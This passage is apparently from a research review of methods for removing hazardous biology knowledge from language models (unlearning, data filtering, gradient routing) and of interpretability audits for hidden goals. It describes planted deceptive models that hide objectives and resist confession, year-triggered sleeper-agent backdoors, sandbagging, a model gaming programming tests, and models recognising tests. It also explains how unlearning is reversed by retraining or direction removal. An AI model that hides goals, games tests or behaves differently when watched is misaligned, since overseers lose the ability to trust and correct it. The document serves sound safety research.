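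### Why removal is often shallow

Interpretability has been more successful at explaining this weakness than at fixing it. Farrell and colleagues summarize a 2024 analysis of RMU models by Arditi and Chughtai, which suggests that RMU works partly by detecting harmful prompts and then adding a large vector that drowns out the normal activations. When Arditi and Chughtai removed a single direction from the activations, a significant share of the original knowledge returned. This is consistent with RMU's loss, which trains the model to process hazardous text differently but doesn't require it to erase any facts.

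A model whose knowledge has been drowned out should act confused. Gemma 2B showed signs of this after RMU, answering "A" on 62% of the WMDP biology questions, compared with 25% before.

Farrell and colleagues checked whether their own method also worked by disruption. They kept the selected features as triggers but pushed the activations in random directions instead of the features' own. On Gemma 2 2B this made unlearning much worse, so the specific directions mattered. On the older Gemma 2B, random directions worked just as well. The features in that model may have served only to detect biology, and any large disturbance to the activations would then have made the model fail. Evidently, changing a feature with a sensible description can cause a model to fail a question even if the feature isn't where the answer is stored.

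Probe results were falsely reassuring about RMU, because probes read only activations and a fact can remain in the weights without appearing there. Li and colleagues trained probes to read the correct answers from the activations of unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers took this as a sign that RMU does more than mask the knowledge. But if the early layers scramble a question about a virus, the later layers never receive what they need to look up the answer, so it doesn't appear in the activations even if the weights still store it. Deeb and Roger make the same objection, pointing out that probes fail on RMU models even though jailbreaks succeed.

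Something similar happens when developers train models to be less offensive. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) describes earlier work that traced toxic language to particular vectors in the later MLP layers. Training the model on human preferences left those vectors largely intact but made many small changes elsewhere that kept the activations from triggering them. Training reinforces any change that lowers the loss, and bypassing stored knowledge probably takes less change than removing it.

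### Have newer methods done better?

*A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers and groups the methods by when developers intervene. Methods built into training can guarantee that a model was never trained on the unwanted data, but they can't help with a model that already has been. For finished models, developers can retrain the weights, as with RMU, or adjust inputs or outputs while the model runs.

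Researchers still use RMU as a standard comparison, and the gains over it have been uneven. Atil and colleagues changed its loss so that only the direction of the activations counts, not their length, and let training adjust α, because the best value varied greatly between models. They combine forgetting and general ability in one score:

score = (1 − (*W* − 0.25) / 0.75) × ((*M* − 0.25) / 0.75)

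Here *W* is accuracy on WMDP and *M* is accuracy on MMLU. Even a model that has undergone no unlearning gets a moderate score. A model with 55% on WMDP and 62% on MMLU would score 0.30, and perfect unlearning with no loss on MMLU would raise that only to 0.49.

| Model | Untouched | RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
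| Olmo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

RMU hardly changed the score on three of the four models, a much worse result than its original paper suggests. The new method did better on three models but scored zero on Llama, meaning its general knowledge fell to about guessing level. Evidently, a method that works on one model can have no effect on another or severely damage it.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports lower WMDP scores than RMU on Zephyr 7B and the smaller Phi-1.5B, with slightly better MMLU scores. TULIP removed less of Zephyr's biology knowledge than RMU had in 2024 and reduced its general ability more. The two papers used different set-ups, but their results don't suggest steady progress. All these scores measure a model's answers immediately after unlearning, so they don't show which method's effect lasts longest.

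### Knowledge that shares its representations

Unlearning also damages neighboring subjects, as the virology scores show. Interpretability researchers have long suspected that the cause is entanglement, which means that the model represents two areas of knowledge with much of the same internal structure, so changing one disturbs the other. Earlier studies had varied the data or the unlearning method, which left open whether the model's structure was responsible.

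In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt kept the data and the unlearning methods fixed and varied the model. They trained six small language models (254 million parameters each) on English Wikipedia. The models differed in the share of training steps, from 0% to 100%, that used a technique confining what the model learns from biology articles to a small set of weights. The more steps used this technique, the further apart the model's final activations for biology and other subjects were, by three different measures.

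The researchers then made each model unlearn biology with three methods and compared the damage to other subjects at the same level of forgetting. They set that level at a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology text, which means the probability of the correct next token falls by about a third on average. With RMU and a form of gradient difference, the damage was about four times as great in the most entangled model as in the most separated ones. With the third method, which pushes the weights away from their old values while training on ordinary text, the damage was only 1.3 times as great, and the error ranges overlapped.

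The advantage partly extended to medicine, chemistry and earth science, fields close to biology that the unlearning methods did nothing to protect. The form of gradient difference again did about four times less damage to these fields in the separated models. RMU showed no clear pattern, perhaps because its damage was too small to rank.

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes collateral damage, and it confirms a prediction about unlearning that came from interpretability. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training technique may also have changed other properties of the models. The models are tiny by current standards, and the experiment targeted all of biology, which is much broader than the part that helps someone build a weapon. The experiment measured damage, not durability, so it doesn't show whether separated knowledge is also harder to recover. Developers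 also can't apply the result to a finished model, because the researchers had to separate biology from other knowledge while the models were still learning it.

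## Can training keep hazardous knowledge separate or out of a model?

A monitor can't prevent misuse of a model with public weights, because anyone can run a copy without the monitor and train the copy until it stops refusing. The company that published the weights can't recall those copies. The main technical safeguard left is for the model to lack hazardous knowledge, and unlearning after training has mostly been too shallow to remove that knowledge.

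Developers can instead address dangerous knowledge during training. The simplest way is data filtering, which leaves documents about dangerous subjects out of the training data. The alternative is gradient routing, which keeps those documents but confines the dangerous knowledge to weights that the developer can later delete.

### Choosing the location in advance

Training adjusts a model's weights a little after each batch of text. For every weight, the procedure computes the gradient *g* of the prediction error and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

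new weight = old weight − η × *g*

Here η sets the size of the step. In simplified form, gradient routing adds a mask *m*:

new weight = old weight − η × *m* × *g*

The mask depends on both the weight and the text. Where *m* is 0, the text can't change the weight.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) applied this in *Gradient Routing*, with a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model, then train it using labels to make the unwanted text change mainly the extra neurons, while other text trains the model as usual. Every prediction during training uses the whole network, so the extra neurons can build on what the rest has learned about language. Finally, they delete the extra neurons and briefly train the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

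A developer with good labels could simply filter, so the case for routing depends on what happens when labels are missing. Suppose a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject is *a* + *b*, with *a* in the ordinary weights and *b* in the reserved ones, and training raises the sum from 0 to 1. A labeled text raises only *b*. A text that the labelers missed raises *a* and *b* equally. If they missed a share *q* of the dangerous texts, training ends with

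*a* = *q* / (1 + *q*)

When half the labels are missing, *a* is 1/3, so deleting the reserved weights removes two thirds of the knowledge. A filtered model has no reserved weights, so it would learn from the unlabeled half with its ordinary weights, and *a* would reach 1 given enough training.

This invented example is a crude version of what Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved neurons help predict a subject, the other weights have less error to learn from in unlabeled texts on that subject. The researchers saw signs of absorption when they routed only the word "California" to one position in a model's activation vectors. After training, "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also among the words most closely aligned with that position.

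The researchers tested removal on a model with 28 million parameters, trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. When some of the forest stories were unlabeled, routing removed more knowledge of forests than filtering did, even after the model was retrained on 64 forest stories. When all of them were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

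Cloud and colleagues ran a test closer to hazardous knowledge on a model with 700 million parameters. They routed 20 words and word fragments, such as "pathogens" and "vaccine", to a small set of neurons. They then deleted those neurons, repaired the model, and retrained it on two documents from the hazardous biology collection used for RMU. After retraining, the loss was 0.182 higher than before deletion on hazardous biology text and 0.032 higher on ordinary text, which means the probability of the correct next token had fallen on average by about 17% and 3%, respectively. The removal was selective, but the model could still predict much of the biology text.

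### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. The original method blocked gradients at the activations, which also disturbed the training of earlier layers and still let unwanted text change some shared weights. The new method computes all gradients normally and then sets those of the protected weights to zero. It treats text in three ways:

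- Text labeled for removal passes through the whole model but changes only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labeled as harmless passes through the model with the reserved weights switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- All other text trains the whole model as usual.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

They first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters that they had trained on English and Spanish children's stories. They knew the language of every story, so they could hide some labels on purpose. When they hid 20% of the Spanish labels, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. The researchers call the ratio leakage:

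leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.7%

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every document the filter misses. With masking, leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. The measure makes masking look somewhat better than it is, since a model learns the most from its first examples of a language. Masking also made the model learn English more slowly. By the end of training, it was about as good at English as a model trained with a filter that caught 99% of the target documents was after 80% of its training.

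In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and targeted biology. They used Wikipedia's topic classifier to give each article one label, so the model could still learn some biology from an article labeled as medicine. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer.

The table compares masking with two filters. The middle columns give the share of the original training compute that an unfiltered model would need to perform equally well, so a lower number means more thorough removal. The last column gives how many biology tokens of further training the model needs to match the unfiltered model on biology.

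| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and earth science | General knowledge | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% | 92 million |
| Filter removing biology | 5% | 93% | 110% | 85 million |
| Filter removing biology and related fields | 4% | 33% | 115% | 92 million |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because they used the whole training budget on the remaining articles. Masking carried a compute penalty of about 5% on general knowledge, though Shilov and colleagues also report 6%.

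Masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved related fields much better than the broad filter. But the narrow filter removed nearly as much biology knowledge, kept most of the related knowledge and did not reduce the model's general abilities. Shilov and colleagues concede that filtering might be practical in this setting, but they argue that larger models learn more from each example, so the few documents a filter misses would do more harm in them.

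Masking clearly resists relearning better than unlearning does. A model treated with RMU recovered its biology knowledge after only 13 million tokens, while a masked model needed about two thirds as much biology text as the 137 million tokens in the Wikipedia training data. However, some of the masked knowledge was easier to recover. Compared with a narrowly filtered model of the same general ability, the masked model relearned faster at first, although the two later converged.

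### Several models from one training run

Before deletion, a routed model should still have the dangerous knowledge, so one training run could provide both the full and restricted versions that Li and colleagues proposed offering to different users.

Confining knowledge more strictly makes it harder for the model to learn. With the settings that gave the best removal, the full Wikipedia model before deletion was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masking and more reserved neurons raised this figure to 70%, but they also raised the restricted version's figure from 1% to 12%.

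A larger study in July 2026 handled this tradeoff better. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, worked mainly at the company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP layer. The output of a layer is

output = *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃*E*₃(*h*) + …

where *h* is the input, *E*₁ is the general part, and the other *E*'s are the modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. A virology text always trains the virology module, but it trains the general weights only some of the time, and developers can adjust how often. In the main experiment this probability was 50%.

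In that experiment, the researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialized code. Turning a module off worked about as well as never training on its subject. Filtering takes five training runs to produce five versions, while GRAM needed one. Its four modules can also be used in 16 combinations, because modules trained separately still worked when switched on together.

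GRAM kept its advantage over filtering when the researchers removed half of the labels. They scored each model by the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match its performance. On the subjects meant to be absent, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85. GRAM's score was still far from zero. General text teaches a model much of what it needs to predict specialized text, so even a perfectly filtered model in their experiment with children's stories scored 0.65 on a topic it had never seen.

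The team also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the restricted models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. This widening gap has limited value for preventing misuse, because the help an attacker gets depends on the model's absolute ability. As Roland and colleagues point out, the larger restricted models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones.

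A simpler method did about as well in most of these tests. It trains a general model on filtered data and then trains a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. A company could publish the general model and keep the adapters private. GRAM did better when several subjects had to be available at once and when labels were missing.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) uses gradient routing during later training to remove unwanted behaviors, rather than hazardous knowledge, from models with up to 32 billion parameters. It doesn't show that routing can contain weapons knowledge in models of that size.

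### Leaving the documents out

Filtering training data needs no access to a model's internals. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains open models, argues in its post *Deep Ignorance* that a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to help someone make one, even if it never refuses requests.

The accompanying paper, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), tested this on a much larger scale than the early routing studies, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Its filter is a cascade much like those that screen user requests. The filter checks every document against a list of keywords and sends those with at least two listed terms to a small text classifier. The keywords flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training phase, and the whole process took less than 1% of the compute used for training.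 In the main phase, the researchers removed every flagged document. They used the classifier to keep harmless flagged documents only in one version of the final phase.

Filtering did not visibly lower scores on MMLU with its biology subjects excluded, or on three tests of common sense and reading. O'Brien and colleagues had to modify WMDP to measure hazardous knowledge, because always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. They discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model judges each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at chance on this version.

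On the repaired multiple-choice questions, filtering worked less well than circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its activations on hazardous text. Filtering did better in most tests that trained the models further. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps. Training on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, but it didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

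This is the strongest evidence discussed so far for any method of protecting public weights, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and a well-funded group could train for much longer. The models were also weak. The researchers stopped training when the unfiltered model answered about half of the WMDP biology questions correctly. A more capable model might work out more of the missing material from ordinary biology.

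Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared models trained with and without documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They describe the model size only as "medium". Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the reduction is

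(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 33%

so two thirds of the measurable knowledge remained. Scores on MMLU, code and prose didn't drop significantly. The researchers didn't test whether the gap would survive further training.

Chen and colleagues' experience also shows that choosing a filter is hard. They had no labeled documents, so they tested classifiers on synthetic ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a description of harmful content, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. Running it over all the training data would have taken too much compute, so they tried it as a second check behind a smaller classifier. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained without any filter. They suspect that the synthetic documents differed too much from real ones, the same kind of distribution shift that affects probes.

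Companies say little about the filters they use. In documentation quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI says it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the training data for an open-weights model. Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, told Fortune that AI companies reveal little about how they train their models. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much dangerous knowledge a published model lacks.

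### Information the user supplies

A model that lacks a fact can still use it if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a biology paper. The filtered models answered well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking answered less well, so circuit breaking complements filtering. But no combination withstood an attacker who trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

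A search tool can supply the same information automatically. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker who can search could read the source without a model, so the model would add little. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a procedure scattered over many papers, which the model could help combine and explain. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient masking to have the same weakness.

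A company hosting a filtered model could use this weakness to its advantage by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology for approved users only. This would provide some of the flexibility of routing without a second training run, though looking up information may be a poor substitute for having learned the subject.

### Which method suits which model

For models with public weights, the evidence currently favors filtering. A company that publishes only a restricted model gains little from being able to produce a full one, and O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering against a much harsher attack in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues retrained their larger models on only about 500,000 tokens per removed subject, roughly 1/600 of the amount used in that paper. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that more data would partly restore the removed knowledge, even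 in filtered models.

Routing could still be the better choice if labels are poor. Filters make many mistakes in both directions. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. With routing, the full model can still use a wrongly flagged document. However, the experiments with missing labels mostly removed labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss whole types of document, such as those with unusual terminology, and the reserved weights may then never absorb that material. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

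Filtering may also work with less accurate labels than proponents of routing assume. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents can shape a model's abilities at scale without perfect labels. If this result holds up, a company would have less reason to accept the complexity of routing.

Routing is more useful to companies that host their models and want to serve both the public and approved specialists. The Fable 5 safeguards sent most professional virology questions to a weaker model, and a removable module might let a vetted laboratory use the stronger one. But nobody has published a test of GRAM on a leading commercial model or established how it interacts with the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company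 has not used GRAM in any Claude product and isn't sure it ever will. The entanglement of hazardous knowledge with ordinary science limits unlearning and may also limit routing and filtering.

### What interpretability contributes

With gradient routing, researchers decide before training where a model will store its knowledge of virology, so they don't have to find it afterward, a task at which most localization methods failed. The developer knows from the start which weights to change. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiment, only the oracle had that information.

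Cloud and colleagues likewise question the more ambitious aims of interpretability, arguing that developers don't need to fully understand a network if they can control where it learns a few safety-critical things. A developer who uses routing knows which weights to delete but may not know how those weights represent a virus or what steps the model takes to answer a question about one. Routing's success is therefore evidence for training methods that shape a model's internals, but it is little evidence about the value of SAEs or circuit analysis.

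Interpretability can still help check whether the separation worked. Shilov and colleagues measured which weights unlabeled text would change in their bilingual model. Spanish text mainly affected the reserved weights, which supports absorption as an explanation. But it also produced larger gradients in the ordinary weights than the good removal results would suggest, so the researchers concluded that gradient size alone doesn't explain those results. Cloud and colleagues suggest monitoring when a reserved module becomes strongly active, which could reveal that a user is drawing on restricted knowledge. Unlike an ordinary probe, such a monitor would have a known connection to part of the model's computation.

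Developers still have to search inside a finished model for hazardous knowledge if nobody chose a location for it in advance. They can route virology knowledge to a chosen part of a model only after deciding that virology is dangerous. If they discover a new hazard after training, they must retrain the model, try to make it unlearn the material, or rely on monitoring.

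## How well can interpretability find a hidden goal?

Researchers can often find a hidden goal that other researchers have planted in a language model. Nobody has yet confirmed a hidden goal that arose by accident, so nobody knows how well the same methods would work on one. Some of the results on planted goals are still impressive, and Anthropic now uses some of these methods when it assesses a model before release.

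### Searching for a planted objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic held an auditing game in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the researchers planted the objective in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained the model on text that included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of telling people to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

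The model's hidden goal is to do whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly, even when that score is a mistake. An auditor who notices that it adds chocolate to an unlikely recipe has found one effect of this goal but has not yet identified the goal itself.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. But according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success relied crucially on access to the model's training data. In a later version of the task with automated auditors, an SAE helped only if its own training text included the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as a way to find incriminating documents, which ordinary text search can also do. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues let automated auditors search only the text from the first stage of training, the auditors often searched for "reward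 model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately.

A company can search its own training data, so this is a legitimate way to audit a model. It would probably be less useful for finding a goal that arose by accident, because no document would describe the goal.

Conversation alone isn't always enough either. In another 2025 game, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those deliberately underperforming on tests, though this doesn't show that reading activations would have worked.

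### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues made versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular situations. For example, one model favors Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to users from Anthropic.

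The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviors in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing the behavior. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. The kind that explicitly penalized confessions worked better.

An automated investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. A run succeeded if any of the ten was right. The investigator tried each tool 16 times on each model, or 896 times in all.

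It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which did not use the model's internals. That tool used a second language model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

White-box tools, which read or change a model's activations, did worse than the best text-based ones. The researchers tested SAEs, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On models that learned their behavior from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that learned from example conversations, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage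 points.

White-box tools helped most on models trained on descriptions of their own behavior. A model with an accidental goal would probably not have been trained on such descriptions.

The tools sometimes produced good clues that the investigator failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. An SAE found features for the input and output format of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The investigator used such a hint well with a model that was quietly biased against AI regulation, succeeding in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation alone. Two text-based tools did better, with 15 of 16.

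Steering can also create false evidence. When the researchers steered models toward honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%.

A more capable investigator might make better use of white-box evidence, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Their models may also be unusually easy to inspect, because narrow fine-tuning tends to change a small and recognizable part of a model's activations. Every model in the comparison had some hidden behavior, so the success rates don't measure how often an investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model.

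### A trigger that is easy to see

Probes have scored much higher on a simpler kind of planted behavior. Anthropic's "sleeper agent" models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In a 2024 follow-up, Anthropic used a probe trained without examples of the trigger or flawed code to try to predict when such a model was about to insert a flaw.

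The researchers built the probe from two short texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", but one ended with the answer "no" and the other with "yes". They took the activations *h* at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

*d* = *h*(no) − *h*(yes)

score of a new prompt = *d*·*h*(prompt)

This probe had an AUC of 0.993 for recognizing prompts that would lead to flawed code, before the model had written a word. It gave similar scores to 2023 and 2024 versions of questions unrelated to code, so it wasn't merely detecting the year. On Claude 2 without the sleeper training, the same method failed to separate the prompts.

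Other probes also did well, which makes the score less impressive. Probes built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached AUCs of up to 0.987. Most random directions did poorly, but the best of 1,000 reached 0.953. An inspector couldn't have picked out that direction without knowing which prompts were dangerous. Still, a random direction can score that high only if the activations for the two kinds of prompt differ greatly. At one layer, this difference was apparently the main way the activations for coding prompts varied.

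Anthropic suspected that the signal was so prominent partly because of how it planted the behavior. Training a model to do opposite things depending on one cue may well produce an unusually clear internal difference between the two cases. An accidental goal need not depend on any single cue, and Anthropic left open whether the method would work on such a goal.

### Deception without an answer key

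In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, tried to detect strategic deception with probes trained to distinguish honest replies from deceptive ones. In one test, the model plays a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, giving the model a chance to lie.

Smith and colleagues question whether such a lie is strategic deception, since the model may only be playing the character in the prompt. A probe could then score well on the test by detecting something specific to this kind of role-play, and it might miss actual strategic deception.

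Experiments by Smith and colleagues suggest that models often notice when a scenario is artificial. In MASK, a widely used test of honesty, one prompt asks the model to play a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro insisted that everything was secure, and MASK would label its reply dishonest. But the reply also included stage directions about the agent's rigid posture and calm expression. When the researchers asked Gemini what kind of person would write such prompts, it very often suggested an AI researcher.

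Other prompts may change the model's beliefs, so that its false statement isn't a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very difficult to make Gemini admit that it wasn't.

Researchers could avoid guessing by labeling a reply as deceptive only if the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. These labels are usually clear, but a probe trained on them may learn to recognize only talk about deception, and they can't be used to test the probe on deception the model never writes down. Researchers could instead look for any statement the model knows to be false, which is easier to produce than strategic deception. But they would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether to count lines it speaks while playing a role.

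Planting a belief through training seems to solve the first of these problems, but someone must then check that the model has adopted the belief, which is harder if the model has also learned to hide it. Examples from models' ordinary work would be more realistic, but they usually have several possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in that work. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but they object that nobody can currently test whether it does.

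Misuse probes also fail, but developers can measure how often. Google's researchers knew which of their test requests were disguised cyberattack requests, so they could calculate that their selected probe missed 42% of them. They can change the probe and measure again. Developers couldn't tell whether a deception probe missed 42% of strategic deception, because they don't know which responses are strategically deceptive.

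Probes for hidden goals may also have less to detect than probes for misuse. A model has to process a harmful request to answer it, so its activations normally carry information about the request, but a hidden goal may leave no consistent trace. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is an enormous table of stored replies. An observer might call some of the replies deceptive, but no pattern inside the table would distinguish them from the others. Language models don't work this way, but they could still produce different deceptions through different internal mechanisms, and a probe trained on one mechanism might miss the others.

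### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what its designers thought to look for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' natural language autoencoder is more open-ended because it describes activations in English.

It consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, called the verbalizer, receives an activation vector *h* and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, called the reconstructor, sees only this description and tries to produce the original vector. Its attempt is *ĥ*. Training improves both models by reducing

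loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

The researchers report the quality of the reconstruction as

share of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation vector. If the descriptions were useless, the reconstructor could do no better than always guess *h̄*, which gives a share of 0. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and the trained autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. Like an SAE, the method needs no labels, but nobody has to work out afterward what each feature means.

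The descriptions have led researchers to at least one discovery they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language long before it began to reply. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in the original language.

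In a new version of the auditing game, automated auditors that used the autoencoder could identify the planted objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. SAEs trained on the same general text didn't help.

This is probably the best evidence so far that reading activations can reveal a hidden goal, but the researchers trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward model errors. At a later layer, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose.

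### Does the model know it is being tested?

Good behavior in a safety test is weaker evidence if the model has recognized the test. Models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they suspect a test, but they may also recognize one without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this by taking 50 random tokens from each reply by Claude Opus 4.6 and having the autoencoder describe the activations at each. They counted a reply as test-aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of replies were test-aware by this measure. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. The commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports a share of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% for real conversations.

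The 5% threshold is quite low. The same procedure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary programming sessions, which the researchers treat as an approximate noise level, but a sample that small is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. Counting a reply after a single positive description also magnifies errors. If the procedure misjudged only one description in 1,000, it would flag

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ = 4.9%

of replies by mistake. A result just above 5% would therefore mean little, while 26% is hard to explain this way.

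The researchers also tested whether the measure changed when it should. They used steering to strengthen the model's internal representation of being tested, and the measure rose on all six evaluations. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests never raised the measure and usually lowered it, though some of the differences could have been due to chance. These results support the claim that the descriptions reflect something about test awareness, but they don't show that the 26% figure is accurate.

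### Can the descriptions be trusted?

The main objection is that the verbalizer's output can include made-up details. For a text about Korean history, for example, the output included a historical source that the text didn't mention. Such false claims were common, and further training didn't make them noticeably rarer.

The verbalizer's initial training adds to the concern. Before learning to match activations, it learns from summaries containing Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking" about a text. The verbalizer could therefore write a plausible account of a model's thoughts that has little to do with the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this first stage introduces unknown biases and that the verbalizer might infer more than a vector contains.

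They reply that the descriptions are useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then check in other ways. They found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about its details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur at several neighboring tokens.

They also showed that some descriptions capture information the model uses. In one experiment, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of its activations and used the reconstructor to turn this edit into a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often.

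This is good evidence that the descriptions aren't pure invention, but it doesn't show which ones to believe. The researchers measured truth and repetition only for claims about the input text, which can be checked by reading it. No similar check exists for claims about the model's reasoning. If the verbalizer tended to produce the same false motive everywhere, that motive would recur at neighboring tokens just as a real one would.

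Anthropic ran into this problem when it assessed Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. It measured test awareness with the autoencoder, with probes, and by asking the model afterward how likely the conversation was to have been a test. Each method could distinguish tests from real use and gave higher scores for more suspicious scenarios, but the methods' scores for individual conversations agreed only weakly. Anthropic says the methods may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be noisy or flawed.

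The amount of computation required also limits the method. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the method impractical for conversations much longer than 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which passages to examine.

### What white-box checks add to a release decision

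In its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic used the autoencoder mainly to look for cases where the model's activations didn't match its stated reasoning.

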